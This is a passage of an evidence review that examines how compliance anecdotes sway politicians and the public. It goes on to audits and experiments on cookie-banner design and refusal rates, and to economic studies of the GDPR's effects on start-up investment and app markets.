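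*Negative Anecdotes Reduce Policy Support*, by British researchers, comes closest to testing the effect of a compliance anecdote. It reports three experiments with a total of 901 people, in samples representative of the UK. Participants rated six policies, including a tax on meat and a 20 mph speed limit, then read some evidence and rated the policies again. Favorable evidence did not significantly change the ratings, whether it was a statistic, an anecdote or both. An unfavorable anecdote lowered both support for a policy and the belief that it would work. Adding a favorable statistic sometimes reduced this effect.

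If that asymmetry is general, opponents of a new rule have an advantage whenever both sides argue from examples. In that case, the pack of gum that Tom Kemp held up in California would help the case for an AI label less than a pet bed would help the case against it.

These findings call for some caution. According to *How Different Types of Evidence Effect Public Policy Support*, an account by BR-UK, the research group behind the project, one of the anecdotes was that household energy quotas would fail because high earners would pay their way out of them. This is closer to a reasonable argument than to a story, so participants may have responded to its logic. Many participants also said that they cared about fairness or personal freedom, which evidence of effectiveness doesn't address. The researchers chose policies that usually have little public support, and a popular proposal might lose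 less support.

Stories of failure can also backfire on people who want a stronger law. In *The Effects of Policy Success Versus Failure Narratives*, Pralle and Thorson (2026) showed participants a short TikTok-style video about either the success or the failure of a public policy. Both kinds of video made the issue seem more important, but the failure videos also made viewers more cynical about the government's ability to deal with it. Klonick argues for better privacy law by describing how the cookie rules failed, and some of her readers may conclude that no privacy law would work. The experiment measured cynicism only about the issue in the video, so it does not show whether disappointment with cookie rules spreads to AI.

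### Politicians and the man at the hospital

In a survey of about 300 elected officials in Chile, most of them local, the officials relied on anecdotes no less than the public does. Legislators might be expected to rely on them less, because they have staff, official reports and practice at making decisions. Cruz (2025), in *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, gave the officials a few lines about Jorge, who had just had treatment at a public hospital. In one version, Jorge says the staff treated him badly and he will never go back, but only about 1 percent of patients complain. In the other, Jorge is delighted, but about 20 percent complain.

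Officials who read about an unhappy Jorge rated his hospital 4.3 out of 10. Those who read about a happy Jorge rated his hospital 6.8, although its complaint rate was twenty times as high. Cruz ran the same test on 1,325 ordinary Chileans, who rated the unhappy Jorge's hospital 4.8. If anything, the officials relied on the story slightly more than the public did.

Cruz concludes that politicians "consistently ignore statistical information," which is more than the experiment can show. The story and the statistic always changed together, so no group saw a different complaint rate with the same story about Jorge. The statistic may have moved the ratings somewhat while the story moved them further the other way. Jorge's opinion was also much easier to interpret than the statistic, because readers had no way to tell whether 20 percent is a lot. According to surveys that Cruz cites, about 17 percent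 of Chilean patients are dissatisfied with their treatment, so the supposedly bad hospital was close to average.

Two other experiments in the same survey had weaker results. In one, officials read either about one man's bad experience with the tax service or about the percentage of users who complained, and later wrote down what they remembered. On a scale from 0 to 2, those who had read the story scored 0.79 and those who had read the percentage scored 0.59, so neither group remembered much. In the other, Cruz expected officials to prefer news headlines that quoted a victim, but about four in five chose an article on drought over one on wildfires, whichever had the quotation.

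### Whether officials notice weak evidence

One person's bad experience is weak evidence about a hospital, and an anecdote about a cookie banner is even weaker evidence about AI regulation. An official who noticed this could enjoy the story without giving it much weight. The experiments have produced conflicting results on how often officials do this.

*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and council members in six Western democracies. The politicians gave less weight to imprecise estimates, mere correlations and samples of whoever was easiest to reach, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, poor evidence persuaded them as much as good evidence did. The more professional politicians did no better than the part-timers.

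American local government staff show much the same pattern. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, surveyed 1,713 city and county employees, of whom only 2.5 percent held elected office. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) describes how participants compared pairs of invented programs in a table and said which, if either, they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 facts about each program, including its cost, its results and how it had been evaluated, to measure how much each fact affected participants' choices.

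The size of a program's effect influenced recommendations most by far. Participants were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect than one with no effect. They were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a program evaluated by a randomized experiment, the most reliable method on offer, than one evaluated by a focus group, and that difference could be chance. A sample of 5,000 people instead of 20 added 3.2 points, and favorable political conditions instead of unfavorable ones added 8.9. Participants also rated an evaluation as sounder when it reported a large effect.

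The wording also mattered. Programs with large effects gained more than 10 points when the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. Reason's article on warning labels gave the effect of soda warnings in percentage points.

These results may help explain why compliance anecdotes appeal to officials. Someone who says that Europe's cookie law produced nothing but pop-ups is claiming total failure, a very large effect, on evidence weaker than a focus group. An official who looks mainly at the size of an effect and hardly at the method will find that impressive. This is an extrapolation, since Spohn and colleagues showed participants tables of facts about programs, not anecdotes. Their participants were also the 0.7 percent who answered an emailed invitation, and were probably more interested in evidence than most.

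An experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States points the other way. Political scientist Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe it in *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, published by Good Authority. Each official read strong or weak evidence about two of four policies, including rent control and cash assistance for low-income people. The strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and the weak evidence came from one small study or an anecdotal report, such as a local news story about a cash program in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

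Differences in the materials may explain part of the disagreement. The People Lab varied an evaluation's method independently of everything else in the table. Bergan's team used real evidence, so the strong and weak messages could differ in what they reported as well as in how reliable they were. A news item about a program in Alabama is also less gripping than an angry man vowing never to return to a hospital. The weak evidence combined anecdotes with small studies, so there is no separate result for anecdotes. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that officials will be swayed by any story they hear.

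### When evidence contradicts what a politician believes

The choice between a story and a statistic matters less if politicians accept only evidence that agrees with their views. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, asked 954 Danish city council members to look at figures for two suppliers of a public service and say which performed better. The figures were invented and took some effort to read, but only one answer was correct. Some council members saw the suppliers labeled A and B, while others saw one labeled public and the other private, a contentious distinction in Danish local politics.

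With the political labels in place, council members tended to misread figures that went against their opinions on privatization. Prior opinions had more influence when there was more evidence, although the researchers had expected more evidence to force people to accept the correct answer. About a thousand ordinary Danes showed largely the same pattern. The team called it "a depressing finding" in Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*.

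Asking politicians to justify their answers does not seem to reduce their bias. Christensen and Moynihan repeated the exercise but had people write an argument for their answer. This made members of the public less biased but politicians more biased, perhaps because politicians defend positions as part of their job.

In an Austrian experiment, candidates for office could choose between evidence that cutting benefits reduces the number of migrants and evidence that it increases poverty among them. *The Politics of Evidence Selection* reports that candidates of the far-right Freedom Party disproportionately chose the evidence that suited them, while centrists chose more evenly.

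An official who already dislikes regulation will probably welcome the cookie-banner story and may misread a study that contradicts it. An official who wants AI companies under tighter control may likewise misread a study of what the GDPR cost. Systematic evidence is better than anecdotes, but people can misread it as easily as they can read too much into a story.

### Mayors who acted on research

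The most encouraging result comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments with Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials. In the first, 764 officials estimated how much an early childhood program would raise test scores. To learn what a real study had found, they could then give up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up about $36 worth. Most officials who saw the results moved their estimates toward them, and they moved further when the study was large. About a quarter did not change their estimates. The researchers found little sign that officials favored results that confirmed their views, though the data could not rule out a modest bias.

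The second experiment measured what governments did. At a convention for new mayors, the researchers invited randomly selected mayors to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter went through several randomized trials showing that such letters work, and the mayors took home a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their town was sending the letters. In the comparison group, 32 percent of towns were sending them, and attending the session raised the likelihood by 10 percentage points.

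That effect lasted more than a year, whereas statistics about restaurant reviews lost most of their influence within a day. The mayors had spent much longer on the evidence, had it in writing and could act on it at once. The policy was also cheap and simple, so a law that a large industry opposes would be a harder test. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well.

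Evidence of failure is less welcome. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* began with a large experiment showing that a widely used program did not work. Policymakers had been too optimistic about the program and lowered their opinion of it when they saw the result, but they then wanted fewer experiments.

### The missing experiment on AI rules

Apart from the Brazilian tax letters, nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys. The restaurants and companies were invented, and a council member who rated a fictional hospital did not have to answer to voters and could not consult colleagues. Cruz points out that real decisions leave time to weigh information from several sources, so the survey may exaggerate the influence of a story. It could also understate that influence, since a constituent crying at a hearing is harder to ignore than a three-line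 story about Jorge. Most of the politicians in these studies held local office, whereas national legislators, the EU and a few large states such as California write most of the AI laws in dispute.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading a compliance anecdote, such as one about a cookie banner or a Proposition 65 warning, changes what people think of an AI bill. The British study comes closest, but its anecdotes were about the same policies that participants rated. Compliance anecdotes are about other laws, and it is unknown how much of people's judgment of those laws carries over to an AI bill.

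The test would not be expensive. One random group would read about a visitor struggling with cookie banners, another would read figures on how the cookie rules affected tracking, and a third would read neither. All three would then rate the same AI labeling bill, and rate it again a few weeks later. If the test found no effect, the result would be hard to interpret, because people who click on banners every day may already have absorbed the story, so reading it again might change nothing.

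## Site audits and experiments on cookie banners

Researchers have studied cookie banners far more closely than stories about them. Computer scientists use programs to record which choices the banners on thousands of websites offer and what the sites do after a visitor chooses. Other researchers show people randomly chosen banners to see how the design changes their decisions. Together, these methods can check much of the cookie story, including how long the banners take to answer and whether clicking "Reject" makes any difference.

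### What an automated crawl records

Most audits use a crawler, a program that opens web pages in a browser and logs what happens. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, ran their crawler from Britain in May 2026. They took 3,000 sites from a worldwide popularity ranking: the top 1,000, another 1,000 from the next 9,000, and 1,000 from further down.

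The crawler loaded each home page and waited a minute without interacting with it. If it found a banner, it visited the page twice more, first to accept cookies and then to refuse them, starting each time with an empty browser. On every visit it logged the cookies and all requests the page sent to other computers. The researchers compared those requests with the public lists of tracking addresses that ad blockers use. Comparing the three visits shows what changes when a user accepts or refuses cookies.

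The crawler has to recognize a banner and its buttons from their wording and position, which is difficult. An earlier tool searched for the word "accept", so it clicked on "NOT Accept" at 13 of 444 sites. Clarke and Mehrnezhad filtered out such phrases and sorted 362 sites by hand.

A crawl still misses a good deal. Nearly a third of the 3,000 sites never loaded. Many of those were addresses that only serve files to other websites, but some were ordinary sites that blocked the crawler or were unreachable because it tried only one form of the address. The crawl covered only home pages, on a desktop computer, in a single month. The visitor's location also affects the results. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, crawled 500 European sites twice and detected 74 percent of the banners from a European internet address but only 65 percent from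 an American one.

The most important gap is that a crawler can record a request leaving the browser but cannot track what happens to the data afterward. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, explains that sites often send advertising companies the normal request with a flag marking the visitor as opted out, then rely on those companies to discard the data. A crawler cannot distinguish the companies that do so from those that keep the data.

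### Banners that hide the refusal

The usual baseline is *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, who examined banners on 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in Britain. All 680 came from five large suppliers of ready-made banners. *Cookiescanner* (2023), a paper about a similar auditing tool, reports that 50.1 percent of the banners had no "Reject all" button, and that the button took an extra click to reach on 74.3 percent of those that had one. A visitor could therefore refuse everything straight away on about one banner in eight. Nouwens and colleagues judged that only 11.8 percent met a minimal reading of European law, which requires no pre-ticked boxes, no implied consent and a refusal as easy as an acceptance.

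Refusing has become easier since then, though audits differ on how much. Clarke and Mehrnezhad found 1,058 banners in 2026, of which 33 percent had no direct way to refuse. Another 17 percent had one but made it less noticeable, for example with a gray outline next to a brightly colored "Accept". The crawler checked only the layout, not whether sites did what their banners said, so the researchers treat the combined 50 percent as a minimum for the share that breaks the law.

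They also count every site without a banner as a violation, which goes too far. Some of these sites may use only strictly necessary cookies, and others may not fall under British law. Still, the 1,003 sites without a banner sent an average of 36 requests each to known trackers, so many of them probably should have asked for consent.

Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, crawled 14,000 sites between January and October 2025 and found more *obstruction*, the practice of putting an option, usually refusal, behind extra clicks. Refusing was harder than accepting on 61 percent of the banners in their European sample, 63 percent in the American one and 57 percent in a global one. Their definition also covers refusal options that are only less visible, so the closest British figure is 50 percent, not 33. About 8 percent of the European banners instead required payment to refuse.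 The German television magazine Hörzu charged €4 to opt out, and 207 companies could profile visitors who didn't pay.

Some of the audit's other results cannot be right. Its main table reports that no banner in any region highlighted its "Accept" button, and the researchers suggest that fines have driven some older tricks out of use. But *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the 500 most popular German websites in which 86 percent of those with a reject option used visual design to push visitors toward accepting. Singh and colleagues themselves name two suppliers whose banners tend to highlight acceptance. The zero counts probably come from a fault in the detector or the table. The figures on extra clicks are more trustworthy because the team checked that part of the tool against 500 hand-labeled sites, and it agreed on 97 percent of them.

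Cookie banners can be hard for blind visitors to use. Clarke and Mehrnezhad had their crawler run a screen reader, which reads pages aloud, and it announced only 39 percent of the banners as soon as the page loaded. With the rest, a blind visitor might have to listen to much of the page before learning that there was a banner. The banners that broke the consent rules also tended to work worst with the screen reader.

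### What happens after a visitor refuses

Klonick argues that clicking on a banner does little to stop tracking. The British crawl supports this only in part, because clicking "Reject" prevented a lot of tracking on most sites. Sites with a banner sent an average of 43 requests to known trackers before the crawler clicked anything, 219 after it accepted and 45 after it refused. Of the 590 sites where the crawler managed to do both, 451 sent fewer tracker requests after a refusal than after an acceptance, 101 sent the same number and 38 sent more.

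Refusing cookies rarely stops all tracking, because much of it starts before the visitor has chosen. This early tracking is the sites' clearest departure from the law, which requires consent first. A little of it may now be legal in Britain, which since February 2026 has allowed some analytics cookies without consent.

Clarke and Mehrnezhad also report that 62 percent of the sites sent more tracker requests after a refusal than before any choice. This is better read as evidence that the early tracking continues than that refusing makes it worse, because the average rose by only about one request. A difference that small could arise because advertisements change from one page load to the next. The 62 percent also includes any increase, so a site that went from 20 requests to 21 counts the same as one that went from 20 to 200.

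Other audits differ widely on how many sites ignore a refusal. The largest one that Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite covered 97,000 European websites and found that 65.4 percent of those with a reject option still set analytics or advertising cookies after the crawler used it. Another, of almost 30,000 sites, found that 21.3 percent set cookies despite a refusal. Singh and colleagues reported "fake opt-outs" on 23 percent of European banners in their main crawl, but in a test of their tool, 58 percent of the domains kept setting other companies' cookies after a refusal.

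Much of this spread comes from differences in what the teams count. Researchers can't tell a cookie's purpose from the cookie itself, and about half of those in the British crawl matched nothing in the databases used to classify them. A rule that flags any cookie left after a refusal may even flag the one that records the refusal. Between a fifth and two-thirds of sites seem to disregard the visitor's answer at least in part, and nobody can yet narrow that range.

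### How the design changes the answer

Audits cannot show what visitors would have chosen on a different banner. Christine Utz and colleagues ran the first large field test of different banners, reported in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. More people responded to a banner in the lower left of the screen than to one elsewhere, and more accepted tracking when they had a simple yes or no than when they had to go through a list. When every box in the list was unticked by default, fewer than 0.1 percent agreed to cookies from other companies.

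Alongside their audit, Nouwens and colleagues ran a small experiment in which 40 people browsed with an extension that inserted different banners. Taking the reject button off the first page raised consent by 22 or 23 percentage points. Birrell and colleagues draw on this experiment and one other to give a range of 20 to 30 points, which they describe as the largest effect of any design change.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, tested the same thing with many more people. They recruited 563 American adults through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a browser extension called Cookie Manager. When a participant came to a new site, the extension could show its own banner, replacing the site's banner if there was one. It passed the answer on to the site whenever it could. Participants knew this, so they had a reason to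 choose what they wanted. (Many American sites have no consent form, and there the extension had nothing to pass the answer to.)

The participants first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. For each person and each site, the extension picked one of six banners at random:

- A neutral design listed "Cookie settings," "Accept all" and "Reject all" together.
- One design left out "Reject all," so that anyone who wanted to refuse had to open the settings.
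- One left out "Accept all" in the same way.
- One put "Accept all" at the top.
- One put "Reject all" at the top.
- One put a bright "Accept all" at the top and grayed out the other two.

Every banner had an X in the corner that let people close it without making a choice. Each person saw different designs on different sites, so the researchers could compare how the same person responded to each.

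With the neutral banner, participants accepted all cookies on 65 percent of the assigned sites and 61 percent of the sites they visited on their own. They refused on 24 percent and 14 percent, respectively. The acceptance rates suggest that deceptive banner design is not the only reason people accept cookies.

Hiding "Reject all" cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points (about three-quarters) on the assigned sites and by 9.4 points (two-thirds) in ordinary browsing. Colors and order always changed the acceptance rate by less than 4 points. Hiding "Accept all" had the largest effect, lowering acceptance by more than 40 points, but no company that wants data would do that.

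Most people who would have refused did not accept instead. Acceptance rose by 8 points on the assigned sites and 5 in ordinary browsing, far less than the 22 or 23 points in the 40-person experiment. The newer estimate deserves more weight, at least for Americans, because it comes from over 23,000 choices. *Designing Consent* (Lin 2026), a January 2026 version of the paper, separates the effect of hiding the refusal option from that of moving "Accept all" to the top. In ordinary browsing, the main response to a hidden refusal option was to close the banner.

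Most American sites treat closing a cookie banner as acceptance. In the survey at the end of the study, however, 52.2 percent of participants believed that clicking the X refused cookies, 21.7 percent believed that it accepted them, and the rest were unsure. Someone who cannot find "Reject" and closes the banner may therefore believe she has refused while the site goes on tracking her. Farronato and colleagues note that European regulators disagree about inaction, which France and Luxembourg treat as refusal and Italy and Sweden treat as indecision.

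The economist Ginger Zhe Jin discussed the experiment at a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026. Jin (2026) pointed out that the most effective way to prevent refusals is also the one websites use most, and asked whether the market could correct this. She had doubts, because people never see what a site does with their data after they click. They may not know that a banner misled them, so they have little reason to avoid the site.

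### The time banners take

In ordinary browsing, participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on the neutral banner and visited about 53 different sites a week. If every site showed a banner, they would spend 7.34 × 53 = 389 seconds, or about 6.5 minutes, on banners each week. At the average American wage of $36 an hour, that time is worth $3.89, which Farronato and colleagues round to $4.

For most people the figure is lower. The British crawl found a banner on only about half of the sites that loaded, which would reduce the time to a little over three minutes, worth $2. Sites also normally remember an answer, so a person who reads the same newspapers and uses the same shops every week does not face 53 new banners each time unless she deletes her cookies. Legiscope's estimate of about 13 seconds a day comes to only a minute and a half a week.

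Even a minute and a half a week is more than an hour a year, which people would presumably rather spend on something else. People who refuse cookies also lose more time when a banner hides the option to refuse in its settings. Opening the settings added about 4 seconds, so they spend more than 50% longer on such a banner than the average visitor.

### Putting a dollar value on each kind of banner

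Klonick favors browser-level consent, a single choice that applies to all sites, but the experiment could not test it. To estimate its value, Farronato and colleagues built a model of how people choose among a banner's options. Refusing has a value of zero to the person, accepting can be worth more or less than that, and the value of closing the banner depends on what the person believes it does. The model subtracts an amount for the effort of reaching an option behind the settings button, and adds a random amount for whatever is particular to the site and the moment. In the model, the person takes the option with the highest total.

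When banners are randomized, choices on the neutral one show how much people prefer accepting cookies to refusing them. The drop in an option's popularity when it moves behind the settings button shows how much they dislike the extra click. The data fit three types of people: "acceptors" (45 percent), who gain from accepting; "rejectors" (18 percent), who strongly dislike it; and "discerners" (37 percent), who mildly favor accepting and are more willing to pick and choose.

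The researchers converted these values into dollars based on the time the extra click takes. Opening the settings takes 4.07 seconds, which is worth just under 5 cents to someone who earns $42 an hour. In the model, a rejector dislikes accepting cookies on a site almost twice as much as making the extra click, so for a rejector on that wage, accepting is about as bad as losing 9 cents.

People can also be wrong about what they are choosing. If someone closes the banner believing that this refuses cookies, the model predicts her click from that belief but calculates how well off she ends up from what the site actually does. The table gives the results in dollars per person per week. Only the differences between rows are meaningful, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

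| Policy | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US practice: refusal hidden, closing accepts | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| European norm: all options visible, closing refuses | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| Best banner: all options visible, closing accepts | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| Best banner, and people know what closing does | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
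| Browser-level consent | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

Replacing current American practice with the best banner is worth about $0.6 a week. Making sure people know what closing the banner does adds $0.2, and browser-level consent adds a further $3.7. About four-fifths of the total gain comes from no longer asking people for consent on every site. Discerners, who like to give different sites different answers, also gain, because in the model the time they save is worth more to them than the flexibility they lose.

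A banner that treats closing it as acceptance is "best" only on average. Rejectors do about a dollar a week better under the European norm, but the other two types outnumber them and slightly prefer this banner. It would be illegal in Europe, since the GDPR requires consent to be given by a clear affirmative act.

The researchers also calculated results for two cases in which people had no choice. Accepting all cookies everywhere yielded $5.81 and refusing them everywhere yielded $4.98, both well above the figure for any banner. Advocates of repealing the consent rule could cite the first number, and advocates of banning tracking could cite the second. The model can't settle that argument because it leaves out how either policy would affect websites that depend on advertising.

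### Doubts about the estimate

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumption of 53 banners a week and on the value of people's time, but the direction of the result is less sensitive to them. Browser-level consent would still do better than the best banner unless the average banner took less than 0.64 seconds, about a twelfth of what it takes now. In money terms, Lin finds that the two would be equal only if people valued their time at $3.10 an hour. Participants also preferred a browser-level tool, by 62.4 percent to the 13.4 percent who preferred to choose site by site.

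The participants were American volunteers who had agreed to let researchers record their browsing, which people who guard their privacy closely would probably not do. The January version adds a follow-up survey to try to address this, covering 320 of the participants, 471 other Americans and 471 Europeans. The three groups gave similar answers about how much they valued privacy and which banners they liked. But the new respondents also came from Prolific, and in the experiment, participants who said they valued privacy highly were only 7 percentage points more likely to refuse cookies. Similar opinions in Europe are therefore weak evidence that Europeans would click the same way.

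Jin wondered whether an acceptance rate of 61 to 65 percent was too high to reflect what people want, given how many say in surveys that they worry about privacy. Some may accept because they fear the site won't work properly otherwise. The participants' explanations give this some support. Of those who accepted, 38.6 percent mentioned trust in the site, but 21.9 percent said accepting was easier and 17.6 percent wanted the site to function. Among the few who chose individual categories of cookies, 83 percent allowed preference and functionality cookies and only 7 percent allowed advertising cookies. If many people accept because they want a working website, the model overstates how much they gain from being tracked.

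Farronato and colleagues also count only effects on the person who clicks. Data about one person can help a company make guesses about others, such as relatives or people with similar habits. Including the effects on these other people would probably make widespread acceptance look worse, but nobody knows by how much.

Websites might also find ways around a choice made in the browser. Jin mentioned new pop-ups and fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its combination of settings, without cookies. Jin said both had appeared after Apple began requiring apps to ask before tracking. If sites could ask visitors to make an exception, answering those requests would take up some of the time saved by the browser setting.

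A smaller problem in the October text is that the section on the model reverses the survey result, with 52 percent believing that closing a banner accepts cookies and 22 percent that it refuses them. This is probably a writing error, but if the calculation contains the same mistake, the $0.2 for correcting people's beliefs is the number most likely to change.

### Law, design and enforcement

People who tell the cookie story are right that banners are a nuisance, and the nuisance is large enough to measure. Blaming regulation alone is harder to defend, because a banner depends on the law, the company's design and the regulator's willingness to act. The studies can partly separate the effects of these three factors.

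The law mainly affects whether a site shows a banner at all. Singh and colleagues found one on 45 percent of the European sites that loaded and on 6 percent of the American ones. Their American sample contained only addresses ending in .us, which few large American companies use, so the true gap is probably smaller. Birrell and colleagues found 56 percent more banners in the EU than elsewhere in 2022. Yet where a banner did appear, refusing was harder than accepting about as often in America as in Europe. Companies seem to hide the option to refuse for their own reasons, whatever the local law.

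The time people spend on banners is also mostly due to the law, or at least to the practice of asking on each site. In the American experiment, hiding "Reject all" had no clear effect on the average time people spent on a banner. Design mainly affects which answer people give, and so whether the interruption achieves anything. A ban on obstructive designs would make consent more genuine but would leave people nearly as annoyed as before.

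The effect of enforcement is the hardest to isolate. Dimova and colleagues replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries to see how their banners had changed. Compliance with the duty to offer a "Reject all" button rose from 2.94 percent in 2018 to 30.66 percent in 2024. The GDPR did not change in those years, so something else must have caused the improvement. Countries whose regulators issued more guidance and took more action had higher compliance. After the French regulator fined Google and Facebook over their banners, Google changed its design throughout the EU.

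This is good evidence that enforcement matters, but not proof. Countries with active regulators may also have newspapers and voters who care more about privacy, which could influence websites directly. The replays recovered only about half of the banners the researchers found by hand, and one of the researchers works for the French regulator. According to Birrell and colleagues, merely telling a site that its banner breaks the law does not reliably improve it, so the prospect of a fine may be what leads sites to improve their banners.

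Banner design varies widely even under the same law. Among the five most popular suppliers, Dimova and colleagues found a reject button on 55 percent of pages with a Cookiebot banner and on 13 percent of those with a Cookies Consent banner. They attribute most of the improvement since 2018 to website owners and very little to suppliers. But the two effects are difficult to separate, because an owner who wants to comply may pick a supplier that makes compliance easy.

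A regulator with more complaints than its staff can handle at once could run a much better test. It could send warnings in random order and use a crawler to compare the banners of sites that had received one with those of sites still waiting. Any difference beyond chance would be due to the warning.

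## Studies of the GDPR's effects on firms and markets

The most serious evidence against the GDPR comes from economists who compared companies and markets in Europe with those elsewhere, before and after the law became enforceable in May 2018. Most of them found that it hurt business: investors backed fewer European start-ups, developers released fewer apps, and profits fell in industries that depend on data. These findings give critics of privacy law better evidence than cookie banners do, but they concern a different kind of harm. A banner takes a few seconds of a user's time, whereas these losses fall on companies and on people who might have used products that were never launched.

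Johnson (2023), an economist at Boston University, reviewed the field in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and concluded that it has "largely—though not universally—documented harms to firms." He co-wrote some of the studies he reviewed, but he is frank about how hard the law is to study.

### Comparing Europe with somewhere else

Most of these studies are *natural experiments*, which compare cases affected by a change in law with unaffected cases, as if the change were an experimental treatment. In the usual method, difference-in-differences, researchers measure how much something changed in Europe and subtract how much it changed somewhere without the law.

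Suppose, with invented numbers, that European start-ups closed 200 investment deals a month before the GDPR and 190 afterward, a fall of 5 percent, while American deals rose from 300 to 330, or 10 percent. If European deals would also have risen 10 percent without the law, they would have reached 220. The estimated effect is the difference between 220 and 190, a loss of 30 deals a month, or about 14 percent.

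The 220 deals are a counterfactual, so the estimate depends on assumptions, including that deals would have grown at the same rate in Europe and America without the GDPR, and that the GDPR did not affect America. If 15 of the American deals happened only because investors had moved their money out of Europe, American growth without them was 5 percent. Europe's expected total then drops to 210 and the estimated loss to 20 deals, less than 10 percent.

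Johnson explains that cases the GDPR did not affect are unusually hard to find. The law covers any company that targets people in the EU, including a Canadian online shop that ships to Europe. Many international companies also applied the same rules to all their customers, as they did with cookie banners. If American companies changed their behavior too, comparing European companies with them understates the law's effect. The GDPR also took effect in about 30 countries on the same day, so researchers could mistake any other shock to the European economy after May 2018 for an effect of the law.

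Uneven compliance also makes the results hard to interpret. In surveys, most firms said they were not ready when the deadline came, and regulators did not fine the online advertising industry until the end of 2020. A small effect could therefore mean that the law cost little to obey or that companies ignored it. Researchers can estimate only the effects of the GDPR as companies and regulators applied it, which may differ a good deal from the effects of full compliance.

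The GDPR also changes which data researchers can see. People who refuse tracking disappear from many of the records economists use, so economists cannot tell from those records whether a customer refused tracking or left.

### Investment in start-ups

Start-ups that handle personal data face legal costs before they have much revenue, and investors may not know whether a product will be legal. In 2021 Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman reported that the number of venture capital deals in the EU had fallen by 26 percent relative to the United States. According to a Silicon Continent essay on the GDPR's costs, the drop was about 31 percent for ventures that relied heavily on data. But investment in European ventures working on privacy and security rose by 50 percent, according to *Academic report*, a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

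A larger follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separated American from European investors. It found that after May 2018, Americans led 20.6 percent fewer deals in the EU each month, relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested in such deals fell by 13.2 percent. Deals by EU investors fell by 13 percent and their amounts by 4.5 percent, but both declines could be due to chance. According to *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by NBER, which issued the paper, the sample covered 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019, and the loss of American investment was about $1.6 billion a year.

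The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the fall in American investors' deals reached 26 percent in the first ten months but had shrunk to about 15 percent by the end of 2019. Americans also joined more deals led by European investors, presumably because a local partner could better judge the legal risk.

A later version of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues, accounts better for other European shocks by adding a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on data and industries that don't. A downturn that hit all European start-ups equally would affect both kinds of industry and cancel out. In the data-heavy industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent relative to the rest.

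This is good evidence that the GDPR changed how Americans invest in Europe, but weaker evidence that European start-ups received less money. If an American investor who used to finance companies alone now brings in a partner from Berlin, the deal drops out of that count even if the start-up receives the same amount.

Jia and Wagman acknowledged support for the June 2025 version from the Data Catalyst Institute, a think tank on data policy. The support is relevant to judging the result but is not a reason to dismiss it, because the method is public and other economists can repeat it with the same commercial databases.

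### The missing apps

The most dramatic claim comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The store offered about 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later, a loss of about a third. The rate at which new apps appeared also fell by 47.2 percent.

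The apps that vanished had few users and together held about 3.3 percent of the market, so their exit did the public little harm. Janßen and colleagues worry more about the apps that never appeared. Developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages weak ideas also discourages some good ones. In their data, the number of new apps that later reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall.

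To estimate how much this harmed users, they built a model of how people choose among apps. Users would lose nothing from the halving of new apps if every app had a perfect substitute, but if no app could replace another, their benefit would fall roughly in proportion to the number of apps. They estimated a loss between these extremes, at about 32 percent of the benefit people get from apps in the long run. This estimate assumes that the missing apps were a random selection, and the loss is smaller if they were worse than average.

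These conclusions depend on the GDPR having caused the decline, but the study has no usable control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the figure ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. Janßen and colleagues take these similar rates as a sign that the GDPR affected apps worldwide, but we would also expect similar rates if something other than the GDPR had removed the apps.

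In a published reply, *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue that the study mostly measured Google removing old and low-quality apps. The number of apps in the Play Store dropped by more than 116,000 on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR became enforceable. Apple's store, where European users spend more, showed no comparable drop. A column in The Irish Times made a similar objection, citing Google's report that in 2018 it rejected 55 percent more new apps and removed 66 percent more malicious apps than before.

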